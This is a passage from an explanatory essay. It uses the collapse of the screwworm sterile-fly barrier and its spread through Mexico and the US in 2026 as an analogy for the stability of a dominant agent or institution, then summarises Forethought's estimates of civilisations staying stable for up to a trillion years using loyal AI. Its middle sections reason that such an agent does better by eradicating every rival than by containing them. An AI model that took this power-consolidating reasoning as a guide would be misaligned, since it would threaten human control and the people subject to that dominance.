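These explanations are compatible. More cattle and more infested animals would increase the number of invading flies, while lower-quality sterile flies and weaker monitoring would increase the chance of missing them. The hazard is the product of the two, so moderate increases in both can raise it substantially. The factory tested its flies for basic functions, but Taylor says there is no direct way to test how well they work in the field. The managers could therefore keep meeting their production targets while the barrier weakened.

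Recovery failed because there was too little spare capacity to produce sterile flies. Releases of sterile flies had ended a 2016 outbreak among deer in Florida, but by 2023 only the factory in Panama remained, because governments had closed another in Mexico in 2012 when the threat seemed under control. Joseph Annelli, a former US animal-health official, said "we are the victim of our success". Taylor thinks the fly's return to the United States was inevitable once it reached Nicaragua, since nobody could produce enough sterile flies to stop it.

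By late 2026 the fly was spreading on both sides of the US–Mexican border. Frias and colleagues report that it had reached 30 of Mexico's 32 states by August. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) counts more than 209,400 animal cases in Mexico and Central America by October, and 116 in the United States by 6 November. *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas* (Kite, 2026) puts the American total at 128 a week later. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies complicates* (Davies, 2026) reports that the fly was still advancing across the Southwest at the end of November, and that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response.

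### Ending a replicator or holding it back

Smallpox and rinderpest can't return from the wild because no wild population remains. A large screwworm population always remained on the other side of the barrier and kept producing invaders. One failure in about 16 years is too little data to estimate the annual risk of failure, but if that risk had been one in 16, the barrier would have had only about one chance in 600 of lasting a century.

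This favours eradicating rivals everywhere over containing them behind a border, at least where the agent can do so. A contained rival adds to the hazard every year and may improve in the meantime, whereas a known rival that has been completely eradicated adds nothing unless someone rebuilds it.

Eradicating one rival does not stop different ones from arising, though. HIV began spreading among people in the twentieth century and the virus that causes COVID-19 in the twenty-first, even as medicine grew more powerful. A dominant agent that has destroyed every existing rival still has to destroy each new one, so its task is more like maintaining the screwworm barrier than eradicating smallpox. It can escape this position only by stopping new rivals from arising or by improving its defences fast enough.

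The screwworm programme's suspected mistakes were all avoidable, and an agent could guard against them by keeping spare factories running and old weapons for comparison. But the programme's managers let its defences weaken despite decades of success, a strong financial reason to continue and an opponent that could not plan.

### Forethought's confidence

Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, mainly because it could stagnate completely and so avoid unfamiliar situations.

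An agent that only has to last for a fixed period could stop improving once its risk of failure was low enough. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, that risk would have to stay at or below about one in ten million per year. To last longer, the agent would need to lower the risk further and develop the technology to leave Earth.

Forethought identifies three more difficulties for a civilisation that must stay stable for billions or trillions of years: alien civilisations, space travel, and unpredictable physical events. People have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its roughly 13 billion years. Forethought considers aliens the most likely of the three to upset a stable civilisation. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks that, more likely than not, a society could stay stable for a trillion years. It also makes the weaker claim that the probability of this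 being possible is at least 20 percent.

These are probabilities that someone could build such a society, but Forethought doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. They also concern the survival of an institution and its values, not the harder task of preventing all evolution among outsiders.

The least certain assumption behind these estimates is that loyal AI systems will be available. Engineers can calculate how much error correction and backups reduce failures, but no comparable calculation exists for loyalty. Over a trillion years, a small chance that all the AI systems share a defect would matter more than any number of independent faults.

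Forethought also argues that an institution needn't be perfectly stable at the start. It could invest enough to last a few decades, use those decades to make itself safe for a few centuries, and so on. Suppose each stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, and the first carries a 10 percent risk of failure. If the annual risk falls twentyfold with each stage, the risk per stage halves, and the institution has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the annual risk falls only tenfold, every stage carries the same 10 percent risk, and the institution will eventually fail.
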